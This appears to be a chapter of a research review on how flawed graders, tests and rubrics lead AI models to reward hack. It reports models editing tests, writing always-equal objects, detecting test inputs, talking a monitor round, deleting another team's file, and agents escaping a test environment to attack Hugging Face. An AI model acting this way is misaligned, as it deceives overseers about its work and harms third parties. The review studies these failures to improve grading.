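Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, measured what happens when a model trains on a grader with a consistent gap. They trained small language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to add specifications to Dafny programs that had none. The models first learned from 3,000 worked examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs. The researchers tested them on 512 new programs.

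The first grader rewarded a specification if it compiled and Dafny's verifier accepted it, so a specification that required almost nothing could pass.

The second grader gave an additional reward if the specification was at least as strong as a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new precondition had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and the new postcondition had to imply the reference's. Dafny's verifier could check both requirements automatically. The table shows the results for the largest model.

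| Training | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| First grader | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Second grader | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the first grader, the share of specifications that the verifier accepted rose by 30 percentage points, but the share as strong as the reference rose by only 3. The pattern was the same for the other four model sizes. For the smallest, acceptance rose from 33.6% to 92.8%, while the share as strong as the reference rose only from 18.0% to 20.7%.

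In one program, a method finds a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. The reference specification requires the returned position to contain "p". After training with the first grader, a model wrote a specification that required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. Yan and colleagues also found postconditions that would be true of any program, such as "500 is at most 5,000". Those are easy to spot, but the princess specification looks sensible unless the reader notices that it doesn't require the position to contain "p".

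The models also left out conditions that the verifier couldn't prove. Dafny's verifier sometimes fails to prove a true condition, so a model that writes a more informative specification risks losing its reward. Grader errors that rejected correct specifications also pushed the models towards weak ones.

The second grader had a gap too. For the princess program, a model trained with it wrote a specification that also covers grids without a princess, for which the method returns (−1, −1). Yan and colleagues describe this specification as strictly stronger than the reference. But it has one rule for when both coordinates are −1 and another for when neither is, so it accepts (−1, 3) whatever the grid contains. Their comparison may have missed this because they ran it with the program's code in place, and that code presumably never returns such a position.

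The results come from small models that wrote no reasoning before they answered, tested mostly on programs that another model had translated from Python. The second grader also depends on having correct references, and in the CLEVER audit about half of the references were arguably wrong. But the experiment shows that adding a check to the grader can improve what a model learns, even if the model's score on the original check falls somewhat.

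A model may also carry what it learns from a flawed grader over to other tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* created 8,993 tasks to test this and found that a model trained to cheat where little is at stake also cheated where the harm could be serious.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

The first grader in Re:Form was too weak, whereas ImpossibleBench, described in the previous section, uses tests so strict that no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. One version changes a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded altered tests that either the original repair or the unrepaired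 code could pass.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. On the version with one changed result, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench setup gave models more tools and many more files, and Zhong and colleagues found that more complex setups generally led to more cheating.

Some models edited the tests, despite instructions not to. This accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. When one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text. Other solutions counted how many times a function had run and gave a different answer the second time, or checked for the test's exact input.

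Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if its original version was easy. They suggest that on a difficult task, a model may need to understand a lot of code even to cheat. If the same is true in training, exploits may start out rarer on hard tasks than on easy ones, though honest successes will be rarer too.

These percentages don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass. Some passes may also be misunderstandings rather than cheating. If a test requires 3 where the description implies 2, a model may treat the description as out of date.

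### Cheating rates in current agents

Gray Swan, a security company, has newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks that agents can complete honestly, and averaged the results over 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and each variant was repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows some of the results.

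| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little because the margins of error are large. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts breaking an unstated rule as "cheating", even if the agent didn't try to fool a scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

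Other measurements probably miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, used a language model to search records of agents' work for actions outside the permitted scope. It treats its results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported from old evaluation records. This helps prevent false positives but does not address missed cases.

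### Whether the grader alone decides the outcome

Models facing the same scenarios cheated at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, so flaws in the tests alone don't determine how agents behave. Newer versions sometimes cheated much less than older ones from the same company, as with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, so developers can probably change this behaviour.

Gray Swan tested finished models, and the ones that rarely cheat may have trained on better graders, so the spread doesn't show that graders matter little in training. A rate of 0.8% is also well above the one exploit per thousand outputs that was enough to ruin the result on a hard task in the earlier calculation. Gray Swan's figures don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would behave after much more training on a grader with a gap.

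A model's behaviour also depends on what it believes about the grader. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decision to game a task depended partly on whether it believed someone was watching, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. The same test suite could therefore produce different amounts of cheating if prompts describe it differently.

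Agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total and no further training. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record.

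### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce exploits. The table gives their results, which come from different tasks and so don't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also rewarding strong specifications | Yan and colleagues' largest model | 37.3% as strong as the reference | 55.3% |
| Hiding the tests | Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 cheated in 54% to 76% | Near zero |
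| Stricter instructions | o3 on contradictory LiveCodeBench tests | Cheated in over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 on contradictory SWE-bench tests | Cheated in 66% | 54% |
| Warnings against cheating | 22 models on cybersecurity tasks | Cheated in 33.0% | 8.5% |

Repairing the tests deals with the cause, but it is hard to finish. At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had serious faults after three engineers had reviewed every task. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after its second audit. The agents used in that audit make checking easier. They can run the code and study how other models failed, which helps to distinguish a task description that is reasonably ambiguous from one that omits something essential.

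Hiding the tests prevents a model from editing them or writing code to fit them. But it also lowered honest performance on the original tasks, because models could no longer use the tests to find mistakes. Zhong and colleagues then let models read the tests but not change them. This restored honest performance and worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests. Models could still cheat by recognising a test's input or creating an object that compares as equal to everything.

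Hidden tests also don't protect a grader if the agent can find them or get around the grader another way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

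Clearer instructions take little effort to write and often help a great deal, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and checked each of the 1,518 records. With the basic prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The harshest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still cheated, and the warnings increased cheating in four. The methods also shifted from searching the web to probing the test environment.

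Monitoring can catch some of the remaining cases. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors, the models detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. One task was to replace an outdated database setting, but the altered test required the old setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to pass the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation.

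Detecting an exploit may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

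## Specifying correctness for open-ended tasks

Engineers can audit a coding test by working out which programs would pass it. A research report or medical advice has no such test, because nobody can write down the expected output in advance. Large software projects have a similar problem, since maintainers might reject a change that passes every test. To train models on such work, developers need another way to describe a good result.

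### How developers grade open-ended work

One method is to show experts two results and ask which is better. Experts are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge instead. The judge may give an overall opinion, or it may go through a rubric that an expert or another model has written for the task. Each criterion in the rubric has a weight. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for the score:

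score = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a task with a single checkable answer is the simplest case, because its rubric has only one criterion.

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give an example of a short rubric that looks complete. A user asks an AI agent to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria:

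- The Q3 sheet has a new column labelled "Total".
- Each total equals the sum of the monthly values in its row.
- No other sheet has changed.

One agent totals each row with a formula, while another calculates the same totals and pastes them in as numbers. Both get full marks, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a monthly figure. If an agent also restyles a header on another sheet, its score depends on whether the judge counts the restyling as a change.

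The rubric has a worse gap, which the paper doesn't mention. Its criteria rule out changes to the other sheets but not to the monthly values. An agent could replace every monthly value with zero, enter zero as every total, and meet all three criteria, much as the empty list met the ascending-order specification. A human judge would object, and a language model might too, but the criteria don't require either to do so.

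### How often a long specification is complete

Suppose an author has a 5% chance of forgetting each condition that a good result must meet, independently of the others. The chance of including all *n* conditions is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three conditions and 13% for forty.

Many rubrics fall between these lengths. The rubrics for the spreadsheet tasks in *GDP.xlsx* (2026) average about 11 criteria. The human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) average 10.4 criteria for general requests and 18.0 for science and mathematics problems.

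In practice, omissions are not independent, because one gap in an author's knowledge can cause several. Someone who doesn't think about pregnancy when writing a rubric for medical advice may leave out conditions about drugs, X-rays and when to see a doctor. The last column of the table shows an extreme case in which the average omission rate is still 5%, but one author in ten forgets half the conditions and the others forget none.

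| Conditions needed | Complete if omissions are independent | Complete if one author in ten makes all the omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 11 | 57% | 90% |
| 18 | 40% | 90% |
| 40 | 13% | 90% |

Clustering therefore makes complete specifications more common, but the incomplete ones lack more conditions. A 40-condition specification lacks two conditions on average in both columns, but in the last column the incomplete ones lack about 20 each.

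Some conditions are also harder to think of than others, which pushes the result the other way. If authors forget four of the forty conditions 41% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, the average is again 5%, but only 8% of specifications are complete. A second author is likely to forget the same four. Even if reviewers had no such shared blind spots, catching 35% of the omissions would raise the original 13% only to 27%. (The average team in the railway inspection experiment found 35% of the faults.)

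The 5% is an assumption and may be optimistic. On 27 spreadsheet tasks, the first rubrics that Hasanbeig and colleagues generated covered 38.5% of the corrections the benchmark required. The researchers' method had found something to repair in each of these tasks, so the rubrics were probably worse than average. A general criterion such as "all formulas are correct" might also cover the same errors as several specific ones.

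### Four predictions from the software evidence

The software evidence suggests four predictions about rubrics:

1. Rubrics will be wrong more often because they omit a condition than because they include a false one.
2. People who review a rubric will miss many omissions until they see outputs that reveal them.
3. Training on an incomplete rubric will make a model's work worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.
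4. Experts will disagree about whether an output is good even when they share the same criteria.

Researchers had already published the evidence used here to check these predictions, so the predictions aren't blind forecasts. Each could still be wrong, and the sections below suggest what would refute it.

### Omissions and false criteria

The software evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Bosch's engineers reported more incorrect requirements than incomplete ones, but Lauesen and Vinter traced most of their requirements defects to unstated demands. The stronger reason to expect omissions is that they are harder to notice than false conditions, as in the sorting example.

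Hasanbeig and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks, using only the request and the original workbook, and then judge the work of three models. It passed 42.6% of the 312 outputs that were clearly wrong, but failed only 2.6% of the 190 that met the benchmark's own checks. The rubrics and judge together were clearly too lenient more often than too strict, though some of the undeserved passes may have come from careless judging instead of gaps in the rubrics.

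False criteria also seem rare in rubrics written by human experts. For the law and finance tasks in *PRBench* (2025), independent experts marked each criterion in the finished rubrics as valid or not, and they agreed on 93.9%. This review covered only the criteria already in the rubrics, so it can't show how often the rubrics left out criteria they should have included.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides similar evidence from software maintainers. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would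 refuse about half of the AI changes that had passed.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. The opposite error was rare in this sample. The tests had rejected good work in only one of the 27 issues where maintainers looked at failed changes.

The models may have been capable of writing acceptable code despite this result. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

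OpenAI's audits of coding tests are the best evidence against the first prediction, since most of the faults they found made tests too strict. A rubric based on a single model answer could also be too strict if it required that answer's incidental details. Experts could settle the question for rubrics by correcting a random sample and counting their changes. If they deleted or corrected more criteria than they added, the prediction would be false.

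### Finding omissions by reading outputs

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people experienced in building software on language models choose criteria for judging a model's output on a simple task. The model had to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, that appeared in a tweet. A tool suggested criteria, and eight participants were pleased with how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. But after grading some outputs, five of those eight wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected.

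The same five participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs did this, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

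When criteria drift in this way, people may be discovering what they want, like the users in Tratt's observer effect, or they may be lowering their standards to match what the model produces. The experiment doesn't always show which is happening, and a criterion that drifts to fit the model's usual output would be a poor one to train on.

Hasanbeig and colleagues automated the comparison of outputs. Several AI agents attempt the same task, and another looks for differences between their attempts that no criterion covers. In the workbook example, comparing the formulas with the pasted numbers would reveal the missing criterion.

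The method worked better with more varied attempts. When it compared the work of three different models, it changed 29 of the 259 rubrics, including 20 that it had accepted after seeing only one attempt. On the tasks whose rubrics it changed, coverage of the benchmark's required corrections rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs based on a single attempt brought no such gain. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the 20 new repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. The researchers tested the repairs on the same outputs they had used to make them, so the improvement on new outputs might be smaller.

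This evidence supports the part of the prediction about seeing outputs, but nobody in these studies counted how many omissions a careful reader would have found without seeing any outputs. An experiment could give one group of reviewers the task and the rubric, and give a second group the same materials plus some outputs. If both groups found the same omissions in the same time, the second prediction would be wrong.

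### Training on incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions that had rubrics, with a fairly accurate model judging its answers. They had three stronger models compare answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they weren't.

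Training had made the answers more complete but worse in most other respects. The table shows the average change in ratings, on a seven-point scale, from the judges who didn't use the rubrics.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for making true claims or avoiding something undesirable. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include, but it is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or padded. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

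A better judge reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Overall quality fell by about one point with the better judge and by 2.26 points with a weaker one. The weaker judge also made more mistakes that training could exploit. Of the criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. For the better judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

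These results fit the third prediction well, but the evidence comes from models judging other models, and judges without a rubric may mark answers down just for being long. The trained model also kept improving on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But about three quarters of the weight in those rubrics rewards answers for what they include, so HealthBench may have the same gap.

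A more decisive test would be to remove some criteria at random from good rubrics, train a model on the rest, and score its work on the removed criteria. If that score held steady or rose, the model would be learning more than the rubric specifies, and the prediction would be wrong.

### How far experts agree

The fourth prediction rests on Easterbrook's point that competent people can disagree about validation. HealthBench allows a large test of this point because several physicians often judged the same answer against the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

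Much of the physicians' agreement in the other 77.5% of cases could be due to chance. They marked criteria as satisfied 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. HealthBench reports 55–75% agreement between physicians, and a grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Rewriting the criteria would probably not remove most of the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and few physicians were unusually strict or lenient. Most of the variation came from individual cases, especially answers that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine uncertainty in medicine made no difference. Better-specified questions would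 help only a little, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

Experts agreed even less about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that a language model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about as often as by chance.

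Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, but it was only 49% across all judgements made after discussion. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. These pairs were selected because the choice seemed clear, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary proposals.

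According to Baig and colleagues, about 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can resolve these. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. A clearer rubric could specify the weights, but someone would first have to choose them.

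The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so more time might have raised agreement. The fourth prediction would be wrong if experts with enough time, full context and precise criteria nearly always reached the same verdict, but none of these studies tested experts under those conditions.

### Whether a rubric has to be complete

A model trained with a rubric that lacks one minor criterion may still learn the right things. The omission calculation does not account for this because it treats a specification as either complete or incomplete. Rezaei and colleagues formalize the idea by assuming that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. The error in each training update is then at most proportional to the total weight of the omitted criteria. Under this assumption, a rubric with 38 of the 40 needed conditions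 could be adequate if the other two have little weight.

The argument holds for a single update, but training repeats the update many times and can keep pushing the model in the same wrong direction. A weighted sum also works badly for some tasks. In medical advice, for example, high scores for tone and completeness don't make up for including a fatal dose.

A more practical reply is that judges can apply common sense. A rubric doesn't need a criterion against setting every monthly value to zero if the judge would reject such a workbook anyway. The medical experiment gives this some support, since the judges without rubrics noticed the decline that the rubric scores did not show. A grader could therefore combine a rubric with an overall judgement, and perhaps withhold the reward when the two disagree sharply.

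But an optimizer can exploit a judge's common sense, just as it can exploit a rubric. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which models learned to praise their own answers as the most relevant advice, which often convinced the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judging model known biases and reliably reproduced this kind of exploitation.

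Asking a grading model to look for anything missing may not work either. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a model was asked to flag medical answers that omitted important information. In early runs, it flagged answers even when its own reasoning found nothing missing. It often detected specific errors, such as fabricated evidence, better when a criterion named them.

Developers can also revise a rubric as its gaps appear, much as software teams revise a specification between releases. Rezaei and colleagues did this during training. At each step, a language model compared pairs of answers and turned the differences into about eight extra criteria. The researchers had told the people who wrote the original rubrics to be exhaustive, yet training with the extra criteria improved results by up to 8% over training on the original rubrics alone.

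*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in the current rubric by generating an answer designed to satisfy it, then asking a reviewer what is still missing. This is like searching for a bad program that meets a specification. An advantage is that developers can do it before training begins.

Revision is probably the best answer to common omissions. It works less well when every output has the same fault, because comparing the outputs doesn't reveal it. One of the failed repairs by Hasanbeig and colleagues accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Conditions that matter only in rare circumstances may also never come up in training, just as some spacecraft requirements appeared only after years of flight.

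People can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to say why, so comparison could plausibly replace the rubric for a workbook or a short essay. But for the research proposals in *TASTE*, experts comparing two proposals initially agreed no more often than by chance. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the selected pairs, and most of the other models were close to chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

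Research proposals may be an unusually hard case, because nobody knew how the projects would turn out. But an expert comparing two pieces of medical advice can also miss a danger that neither mentions, and then choose the better one without noticing that both are unsafe.
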